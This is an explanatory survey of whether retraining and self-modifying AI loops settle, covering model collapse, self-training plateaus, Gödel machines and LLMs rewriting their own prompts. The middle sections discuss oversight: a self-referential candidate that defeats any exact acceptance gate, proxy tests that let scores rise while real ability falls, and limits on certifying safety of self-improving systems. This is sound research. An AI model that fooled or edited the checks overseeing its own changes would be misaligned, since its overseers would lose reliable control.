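Let G(θ) be the weights that best fit the data generated after a model with weights θ is put into use. Repeated retraining then follows θₜ₊₁ = G(θₜ). It reaches a fixed point when G(θ) = θ, meaning that retraining returns the same model. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such a model performatively stable.

"Performative Prediction" gives an example that shows why a stable model need not be the best one to deploy. A model predicts coin flips, and its predictions influence the coins. Each coin has a feature x, which is +1 or −1. The model gives heads a probability of 1/2 + θx, but the true probability is 1/2 + (μ + εθ)x, so retraining replaces θ with μ + εθ. If μ and ε are both 0.2 and θ starts at 0, retraining moves θ to 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, approaching 0.25. At 0.25 the predicted probabilities are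 exactly right, and the average squared error is 0.1875. At θ = 1/3 the predictions are too extreme, but the error is lower, at 0.1833, because extreme predictions make the coins more biased and so easier to predict. Retraining would move θ from this better value back to 0.25.

### How weak the feedback has to be

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough. Their theorem uses three numbers:

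- The sensitivity ε limits how far the data move, on average, per unit of change in the weights.
- The smoothness β limits how much the gradient changes per unit of change in the weights or the data.
- The strong convexity γ is the least curvature that the loss has in any direction.

If two models differ by a distance Δ, their data differ by at most εΔ, which changes the gradient by at most βεΔ. Because the loss curves upwards by at least γ, its minimum moves by at most βεΔ/γ. Each round therefore multiplies the distance to the fixed point by at most εβ/γ, and retraining converges geometrically when ε is below γ/β. If εβ/γ is 0.5, ten rounds shrink the distance at least 1,024-fold. A thousandfold reduction can take 66 rounds if εβ/γ is 0.9 and 688 if it is 0.99.

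If the ratio is above 1, retraining can move a model away from a fixed point. For example, suppose the loss is (θ − z)²/2 and the data depend on the model through z = 1.1θ − 0.1. The fixed point is θ = 1, but a model that starts 0.01 away from it is about 1.2 away after 50 rounds. Retraining can also fail to settle when the loss is not strongly convex. Perdomo and colleagues give a loss with no curvature for which retraining alternates between 1 and −1 forever, however small the sensitivity.

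The condition is sufficient, but a particular loop may settle without meeting it. In one simulation, a bank scored 18,357 loan applicants, who adjusted three of their ten features in response to the model. Retraining converged within a few rounds when the applicants responded weakly and diverged when they responded strongly. A variant that took only one gradient step per round also converged under weak responses, although none of the tested settings met the theorem's condition for that variant.

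Neural networks generally violate strong convexity, since their loss can be flat or curve downwards in some directions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves convergence without convexity in the weights by making a different assumption about how the data respond to the model. When retraining fails, other methods of finding a fixed point may not help. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding one becomes as hard as finding Nash equilibria in general games once the ratio is slightly above 1, even with a quadratic loss and data that respond linearly. For a tolerance of 0.001, the paper's hard cases need a ratio of no more than about 1.07.

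Some retraining loops have no fixed point. Suppose the model predicts a number θ between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 if θ is at most 1/2 and 0 otherwise. Starting from 0, retraining on only the latest outcome gives the predictions 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. But if the developers keep all past outcomes and train the model to predict their average, the predictions are 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2 and so on, and they approach 1/2.

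*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) proves that retraining with a no-regret learning rule leads to a stable mixture of models, however the data respond to them. A learning rule has no regret if, over many rounds, its average loss ends up no higher than that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. If the developers then pick at random among all the models the rule produced, the mixture is stable in the sense that no single model would have done better on the data the mixture causes. For convex losses, any gap between the mixture's loss and that of the best single model shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by √T after T rounds. Gradient descent isn't guaranteed to have no regret when the loss isn't convex, which makes the result hard to apply to neural networks.

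### A loop that settles in a useless state

Generative models can produce their own training data directly. The simplest one is a Gaussian, or bell curve, with a mean and a variance. Fit it to 100 numbers, draw 100 new numbers from the fitted curve, fit the next curve to those, and repeat. The usual method, maximum likelihood, sets the variance to the average squared distance from the sample mean. Since the sample mean lies closer to the sample than the true mean does, this estimate is too low by a factor of 1 − 1/100 on average. After k generations, the expected variance is

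Vₖ = 0.99ᵏV₀

and it halves in about 69 generations. The loop settles on a curve of zero width that produces the same number every time. A forecaster can calculate how fast this happens but not which number it will be. The mean takes a random step in each generation, and the steps add up to a total variance of V₀, so the final number typically lies one original standard deviation from the true mean.

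Dividing by 99 instead of 100 when estimating the variance keeps its expected value constant, but the variance still goes to zero with probability one. In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) calculated how quickly this happens. A few runs with very large variance keep the average constant, while in a typical run the variance halves about every 68 generations. The time to collapse grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples per generation, so with a million samples it would take a very long time.

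Collapse begins with the rare words. Suppose each generation produces a text as long as the original by sampling words at their frequencies in the previous text. A word missing from one text then can't appear in any later one. By the formula of Suresh and colleagues, a word that occurs ten times in the original has about an 82% chance of surviving ten generations, and a word that occurs once has about a 16% chance.

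Drawing more samples in each generation than in the last can prevent the collapse. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) studies the same loop with sample sizes that can change between generations. In the Gaussian example, if generation k uses 100 × k² samples, the expected variance never falls below 98% of its original value. If generation k uses 100 × k samples, the expected variance goes to zero, but takes around 10³⁰ generations to halve.

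Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues brought the problem to wide attention with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses rare cases, from late collapse, in which its output barely resembles the original data. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million weights, on Wikipedia text and used it to generate a dataset of the same size. They then trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process with five random seeds.

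They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is lower for better models. Fine-tuning on the real text had reduced it from 115 to 34. When later generations were trained without any real text, they lost some performance, which the paper gives as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". When each generation was also trained on a random 10% of the real text, the degradation was minor. But those models were also trained for ten passes through the data instead of five, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the real text.

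### Keeping the real data

Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, calculated how much real data is enough. Each round trains on all the real data plus λ synthetic examples per real one. Let d be the distance between the real data and the best distribution the model can represent, α the least curvature of the loss near that best model, and L how fast the curvature changes with the data. Retraining is stable near the best model if

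x = λ(1 + Ld/α) < 1/2

and each round then multiplies the remaining error by about x/(1 − x). For a model that can represent the data perfectly, d is zero and x equals λ. A thousandfold reduction then takes 7 rounds with λ = 0.25 and 35 with λ = 0.45. The theorem assumes unlimited samples and a good first model. With finite samples, the later models stay near the best one but don't converge to it exactly.

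The researchers tested this with image generators. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs, one generator was stable for every λ from 0 to 1, so the formula's limit of 1/2 was too cautious there. On 70,000 pictures of faces, the same type of model was stable only for λ below 0.5, but nobody measured L, d and α to predict that limit in advance. Every model diverged when it trained only on its own images.

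In that loop, the share of real data stays constant. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested what happens when synthetic data accumulate alongside the real data. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million weights on 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. Each model then generated a new set of stories as large as the original, and the next model was trained from scratch on data that included them. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the loss on held-out stories rose from generation to generation. When they were added to the old ones, the loss stayed level or fell. This was true at every model size. More purely synthetic text slowed the damage but didn't stop it, so the benefit of accumulating data didn't come from quantity alone.

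A chain of linear models explains the difference. Each new batch of synthetic data has a random error, which passes in full to the next model if the batch replaces the old data. If the batch is instead added to i − 1 earlier ones, its error shifts the fit by only 1/i as much, and so adds only 1/i² as much squared error. The table adds up these errors in units of the first model's error.

| Models trained | Replace the data | Replace with ever larger synthetic sets | Accumulate |
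|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.6 |

With accumulation, the total never exceeds about 1.64, even though only a thousandth of the data is real by the last row. *Context Collapse* (2026) proves that under replacement the error grows without limit with probability one, not just on average. Experiments haven't always matched the theory closely. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' own test with a face-image generator, the error still rose under accumulation, though much more slowly than under replacement.

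Later research shows that accumulating data isn't always enough to prevent collapse. In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) proved that under standard regularity conditions the error stays bounded even as the share of real data goes to zero, provided the sample size grows slowly with the number of generations. But they also constructed families of distributions for which the first model is excellent and the second can be bad, even though the training set still contains all the real data. They think neural networks mostly satisfy the regularity conditions, at least approximately. One condition looks doubtful, however, because it requires every small change in the weights to change the model's output, and the two-weight network with output ab has a curve of weights that all give the same output.

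A bounded error can still be larger than the error from using real data alone. *Model non-collapse* (2025) proves that, for estimates of word-like frequencies, this happens with even the best method if the share of real data falls to zero, however slowly. Some researchers count this as collapse, while others require the error to grow without limit, which explains part of the disagreement that *Position* (2025) describes.

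Developers can also change the training itself. *ForTIFAI* (2025) gives more weight to tokens that the model finds unlikely, which counteracts the loss of rare cases. Such a correction has to be the right size. In the Gaussian case, if each generation trains only on samples more than 0.1 standard deviations from the mean, the variance grows by about 7.5% per generation instead of shrinking by 1%, and doubles in about ten generations.

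### Language models that learn from their own answers

In self-training, a language model answers a set of problems, a checker discards the wrong answers, and the model trains on the rest before the next round. The checker adds information that a purely synthetic loop lacks, so the model can improve. But most of the answers that pass are for problems the model can already solve. Suppose it solves 50 problems 90% of the time and another 50 problems 2% of the time. With four attempts at each, it produces about 180 correct answers to the easy problems and 4 to the hard ones, so about 98% of the next training set teaches it little.

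*Better, Faster* (2026) suggests that this imbalance is why two well-known methods, STaR and ReST-EM, first improved a small Qwen model on medical questions and then made it worse within five rounds. The paper's own method, which collects more of the hard examples, improved the model in all five rounds, though by less each time.

Other loops stopped improving even earlier. In *EvoCoT* (2025), the average score of one 1.5-billion-weight model rose from 63.6 to 66.7 in two rounds and didn't improve in the third. The score of a 7-billion-weight model rose from 51.2 to 53.5 and then fell to 52.9, and a Llama model got worse after the first round. *ImProver 2* (2026) trains a model to rewrite mathematical proofs. One measure of proof quality peaked in the second round and two others peaked in the third.

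Some training loops use the model's own answers instead of a checker. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the model trains on the majority of three of its own attempts. If it chose an answer with probability p before, it chooses it with probability 3p² − 2p³ afterwards. A probability of 0.6 rises to 0.97 in five rounds, and one of 0.4 falls to 0.03, so the model converges on whichever answer was more likely at the start. If the correct answer starts at 0.6 on 70% of the questions and at 0.4 on the others, accuracy rises from 54% and levels off at 70%. In this example, a forecaster who knows the starting probabilities can calculate both the ceiling and the number of rounds needed to get close to it. In a real model, learning one answer also changes others, so the calculation no longer holds.

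*StudyBench* (2026) ran five self-improvement loops on an 8-billion-weight Qwen model and tested whether it could apply textbook material to olympiad problems. Three loops changed the weights and two changed only the text given to the model. All five ended in a noisy plateau or a decline. They used between 8 and 614 GPU-hours, and the loop that used the most didn't reach the highest plateau.

The number of useful training rounds depends on the supply of problems as well as the model. In *SWE-growth* (2026), one model planted faults in software and another learned to repair them. The best scores on a repair benchmark were 32.0%, 32.6% and 33.3% when training started from 101, 400 and 1,000 tasks, and the larger sets kept producing gains for more rounds. On a different kind of task, the largest set gave the lowest score. In *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*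 (2025), a model wrote programs to solve visual puzzles and trained on its own attempts. More searching within a round eventually stopped improving the results, but with each further round of training they levelled off at a higher point.

No published work seems to have predicted in advance the round in which a language model's gains from self-training would stop. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (2026) proves a lower limit on the model's performance after one more round, which rises with the number of questions and of answers per question, but this doesn't show when improvement will end. In practice, teams recognise the plateau once it has arrived. *SWE-growth*, for example, stopped training when scores on a separate development set levelled off.

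*Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) uses an explicit rule to detect a plateau. After each iteration, it divides the improvement by the amount of added data, smooths the result, and declares a plateau when every value in a recent window is below a threshold. The paper notes that the model may still be able to improve at that point if the test has stopped being informative. Its system therefore continues past a plateau by switching to a finer diagnosis of errors, then to harder problems, and finally to related tasks.

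## Do systems that rewrite their own code or prompts settle?

When developers retrain a model on its own output, the retraining program stays the same. Other systems change that program, or the written instructions that steer a language model. Whether such a system settles depends largely on the rule for accepting or rejecting each change.

### Changing only after a proof

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any part of its own code. It makes a change only after it finds a mathematical proof that the change will raise its expected utility, the score it would earn on average. If its axioms are correct, every change is an improvement.

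A machine that rewrites itself only when it can prove the change is an improvement will miss many good changes. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) explain why in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, using a simple score. A program scores 1 if it halts with output 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. To prove that a rewrite is an improvement, the machine has to prove that its current program scores 0, which can mean proving that the program never halts. No fixed, reliable set of axioms can prove this for every program that runs forever, so infinitely many real improvements can't be proved from those axioms.

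If a Gödel machine runs out of provable improvements, its code stops changing, even though better versions may exist. An observer usually can't tell that this has happened, because the search for the next proof looks the same whether or not it will eventually succeed.

### A candidate that defeats every exact gate

Most self-improving systems use a test suite or an automated reviewer to accept or reject each proposed version, which takes less work than a proof. Moser and colleagues call this check a gate, and ask whether a gate that always gives an answer could accept every improvement and nothing else.

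They prove that it couldn't, by showing how to build a candidate that any given gate will misjudge. Suppose the current program earns 0. On the input 0, the candidate does the following:

1. It runs the gate on the current program and on its own text.
2. If the gate accepts, it outputs 0.
3. If the gate rejects, it outputs 1.

A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can refer to its own text in this way. The candidate earns 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it, so the gate either accepts a candidate that is no improvement or rejects one that is.

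The proof works for any score that depends only on what a program computes, as long as some programs score higher than others. A gate that only has to pick one good candidate from a list can fail too, because the list can consist of a similar trap and copies of the current program. A gate that makes random choices can't be right at least two thirds of the time on every candidate. If it could, an ordinary program could work through all its possible choices and take the more probable verdict. Keeping the gate secret makes the trap harder to build, but the trap still exists. The theorem doesn't cover gates that consult a person.

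### What this implies about settling

This result is about certifying improvement and implies very little about settling. A system settles immediately if its gate rejects every change, but it may alternate between two versions forever if the gate accepts every change. A perfect gate, if one could exist, would also make the system settle under the simple score above, because that score can rise from 0 to 1 only once.

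Moser and colleagues show that the guarantees hold again if the gate limits the number of candidates and the number of steps each one runs, because it can then check them all. The trap no longer works because the candidate would have to run the whole gate within its own time limit, so it runs out of time and scores 0.

A gate of this kind can also force the code to stop changing. If a test has 100 tasks and the gate accepts a new version only when it solves more of them than the current one, the gate can accept at most 100 changes. This limit holds only if the test gives the same result each time and the system can't edit the gate. Even then, we can't predict when the last change will come, because any number of proposals may fail before the next improvement.

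The version the system settles on may be worse than the one it started with, because the limited test is only a proxy for real quality. Moser and colleagues show this with a chain of updates on ten tasks. The first version solves all ten but takes longer than the time limit, so it scores 0. Each later version solves one more task within the limit but can no longer solve one of the others. After five updates, the test score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the system can solve at all has fallen from 10 to 5. None of the updates is designed to exploit the gate. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

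### Can a safety certificate outlast the next change?

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, claims that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system whose output for each input has permanently stopped changing. The system's code may still change.

The argument rests on Henry Rice's 1953 theorem that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all computable functions have the property or none does. Gumbau Mezquita uses the theorem to argue that, under certain conditions on the update rule, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next update will preserve its safety status. This part does follow from Rice's theorem, but it only rules out an algorithm that works for all programs.

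The conclusion about a particular system doesn't follow. Let "safe" mean that a program halts on every input, and suppose each new version runs the current one on inputs 0 and 1. If the two outputs are the same number, the new version outputs that number plus one, whatever its own input is. Otherwise it runs forever. This update rule makes some safe programs unsafe and meets the theorem's other conditions. But if the first version always outputs 0, the second always outputs 1, the third always outputs 2, and so on. The function changes at every update, and a short proof by induction shows that every version is safe.

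Gumbau Mezquita also claims that no algorithm can decide whether the next version will be safe, even when the current one is known to be. This is false for the update rule in this example, where running the current version on 0 and 1 is enough to decide, but true for some other rules. Suppose the current version always outputs n, and the next version halts on input y only if program number n is still running after y steps. The next version is then safe only if program n never halts, which no algorithm can decide for every n.

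He notes that his result doesn't show self-modifying systems to be unsafe. He also holds that a system is no longer general once its function has stopped changing. That depends on how "general" is defined, since a universal Turing machine has a fixed function and can run any program.

In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) considers a gate that accepts or rejects each proposed change to a system's weights based on a few measured features. Safe and unsafe changes overlap in these features, so a gate that accepts fewer unsafe changes also accepts fewer safe ones. If it accepts an unsafe change with probability δ, it accepts a safe one with probability at most Cδ^β, where C and β are constants and β is less than 1.

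A team can keep the expected number of unsafe changes finite over an endless run by lowering δ at step n in proportion to 1/n^p, with p above 1. Scrivens proves that, if the overlap is of a suitable kind, this schedule also makes the expected number of accepted safe changes finite. With probability one, the gate therefore accepts no changes after some point, and the system settles because the gate keeps getting stricter, whether or not good changes remain. A slightly slower schedule, such as 1/(n ln²n), may allow endless safe changes while keeping the total risk finite.

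The limit is also severe in finite runs. In one example, the features of safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves one standard deviation apart, and the values of δ add up to 1 over the run. Even if every proposal were safe, the best gate would accept on average only about 33 proposals in a run of 10,000, or 87 in a run of a million.

A gate can avoid this limit if it has a proof that a whole region of weights is safe. Scrivens starts from weights that someone has verified as safe by a margin m, and uses an upper bound L on how much the behaviour can change per unit of change in the weights. All weights within a distance of m/L are then safe, so the overlap that limits the other gates doesn't occur inside that ball, and the gate can accept any change that stays within it. The certificate is permanent, so the system can keep changing its function forever inside the ball, but it needs a newly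 verified starting point to go further. The advantage comes from knowing more about the weights, and a classifier with the same knowledge could use the same rule.

Scrivens tried the method on GPT-2, a small language model, with 147,456 adjustable weights. A change counted as safe if the model's perplexity stayed below twice its starting value. All 50 random changes tested inside the ball were safe. But Scrivens estimated L from samples instead of proving it. Also, if 6% of all changes in the ball were unsafe, a test of 50 random changes would still find none of them about 5% of the time.

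### A score with a ceiling

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) uses a simpler argument. If a quality score can't exceed 1 and every round of revision raises it, the total gain can't exceed the difference between 1 and the starting score. A system that starts at 0.6 can gain at most 0.4, so at most 40 rounds can each raise the score by 0.01 or more.

The argument gives the number of rounds but not when they occur, as with the guaranteed flat stretches of a falling loss. The 40 rounds might be the first 40 or be spread over a million. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe the result as strict diminishing returns, but the gains don't have to shrink from each round to the next. For example, a hundred rounds could gain 0.001 each and the next could gain 0.2.

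The argument also applies only to the score. A system can keep rewriting its code without changing its score, so the score can settle while the code doesn't. If some rewrites lower the score, the limit of 40 no longer holds, because the system can lose and regain 0.01 forever.

The researchers apply the argument to coding agents, which consist of a language model and a scaffold of tools, tests and prompts. They assume that frozen weights limit the quality a model can reach, whatever its scaffold. Below that limit, rewriting the scaffold might let the agent make changes it couldn't make before, so its gains could pick up again. For example, an agent could write a script that tests one part of a program in isolation, then use it in later rounds to check repairs it couldn't check before. An auditor who looked only for changes in the weights would miss this kind of change. The possibility of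 renewed gains is a hypothesis that the researchers haven't tested.

### What coding agents have shown so far

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues measured how much agents gain from revising their work. An agent had four rounds to fix each of 55 real software problems from SWE-bench Lite, a public benchmark. It used either Claude Haiku 4.5 or the stronger Claude Sonnet, and the researchers varied what it learned about its previous attempt, for 1,650 runs in all. They scored each attempt by the share of tests it passed. The three rounds of revision raised the best score so far by an average of 0.097, 0.036 and 0.033 with Haiku, and by 0.156, 0.068 and 0.029 with Sonnet. At most 2.9% of the rounds made the code worse.

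These figures don't show that the agents were running out of possible improvements, because the program stopped each run once the task was solved and then counted that task as zero gain. If an agent had a 50% chance of solving each remaining task in every round, the average gain would be 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125, even though the agent was no worse at revising. The remaining tasks also tend to be harder.

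The same researchers examined 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a software company, containing 1,211 saved changes (commits). In 70% of the sessions with more than one commit, the number of lines added and deleted declined. But 9,395 sessions from before AI tools showed the same pattern. With each commit, the amount of change fell to about 0.77 of its previous value in the AI sessions and 0.86 in the earlier ones. People also tend to make large changes first and polish later, so the decline may not come from a limit on what the AI can reach.

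The agents in both data sets revised other software, not themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer to self-modification because it rewrites its own scaffold, though its model's weights stay frozen. Unlike Schmidhuber's machine, it doesn't need a proof for each change. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Xue and Yang, in which a model designed its own improvement process as it ran. This worked better than other improvement pipelines with a strong model but worse with a medium one. That result fits the idea that the model limits what a new scaffold can achieve, but it doesn't show whether either system had stopped changing.

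To find out, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose keeping the model fixed and adding abilities to the agent one at a time: running tests, then searching code, and finally writing tools and keeping them for later rounds. Every run would continue after success, which would remove the problem with the earlier averages. If their hypothesis is right, only an agent that keeps its own tools can reach a plateau and later rise above it in the same run.

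### Six models that rewrote their own prompts

Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let language models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. The weights never changed. Each model started with an empty prompt and went through a loop:

1. It read the current prompt and a note from the previous version.
2. It drafted a new prompt and tried it out in test conversations with itself.
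3. It adopted the draft, rejected it and tried another, or declared convergence, which ended the run.

In each run, a model was told to do whatever it liked, make itself happier, or make itself better. Six models did three runs under each instruction, for a total of 54. The table shows how many runs ended in a declaration of convergence.

| Model | No goal | Happier | Better | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
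| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 |
| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 6 of 9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 4 of 9 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 9 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 9 |

Both Claude models declared convergence in every run, usually after one to three versions and never after more than ten. GPT-4o did so in only 11% of its runs. Convergence also depended on the instruction, with 15 of 18 runs converging when no goal was given but only 7 of 18 when the task was to become better.

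A model that didn't declare convergence might have stopped later if its run had continued. Most of these runs ended because Stroganov had set a limit of 20 versions. In one run, Grok-4 declared convergence at version 20, so the run would have counted as a failure under a slightly lower limit. Grok-4's three attempts to become better ended at version 18 or 19, when they reached a technical limit on input length. Stroganov extended one GPT-4o run to version 101, and the model still didn't stop. But a model with a 2% chance of stopping at each version would get through 20 versions without stopping 67% of the time, and through 101 versions 13% of the time.

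The samples are also small. A model that never stops in three runs could still have as high as a 63% chance of stopping, at 95% confidence. Each Claude model stopped in all nine of its runs, which puts its chance of stopping above about 72% at the same confidence level. The models date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and each came with hidden defaults that Stroganov couldn't control. Claude helped write the paper, though programs recorded the outcomes automatically.

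The prompts that didn't settle kept changing in different ways. In GPT-4o's long run, the prompt mostly stayed at 200 to 300 words, but as the model tried to become better, typically about 30% of the distinct words in each version were new. Many edits only replaced one adjective with another, such as "Enhanced" with "Unbounded". One of Grok-4's prompts grew from 78 words to 212 through tiny additions, such as "health literacy" in a list of values. In one run, Gemini-3 Pro cycled loosely through personas. It called itself a gardener in versions 5, 11, 15 and 20 and a weaver in versions 10, 14 and 19, and in each new prompt it criticized the previous persona.

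Stroganov also tested whether the changes affected the answers. He took pairs of consecutive prompts from the runs that aimed at becoming better and generated one answer with each. The same model, using the earlier prompt, then chose the better answer without being told which prompt had produced which. It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and he counted only verdicts that matched. He left out Gemini-3 Pro because its base model was no longer available.

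In all 20 comparisons for GPT-4o, reversing the order of the two answers reversed the verdict. This may mean that its behaviour hardly changed while its prompt kept changing, but a judge that always chose the first answer it saw would give the same result. GPT-5.1 chose the earlier version's answer 8 times and the newer one's 3 times, with 7 undecided, so by its own judgement its changes made it worse more often than better. Claude Opus chose the newer version's answer in 7 of 10 comparisons, but most of those wins came from the first step, when it replaced the empty prompt.

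A model's declaration of convergence doesn't establish that its prompt is a fixed point. The models' outputs were partly random, and a declaration ended the run, so each run records only a single decision to stop. In the runs that aimed at becoming better, the models wrote 631 notes and declarations without once raising the possibility that a difference between two versions might be due to chance. The same model also stopped at very different prompts. Claude Sonnet's final prompts ranged from 8 to 203 words across its three attempts to become happier. To test for a fixed point, a researcher would have to restart the loop many times from the final prompt and count how often the model changed it.
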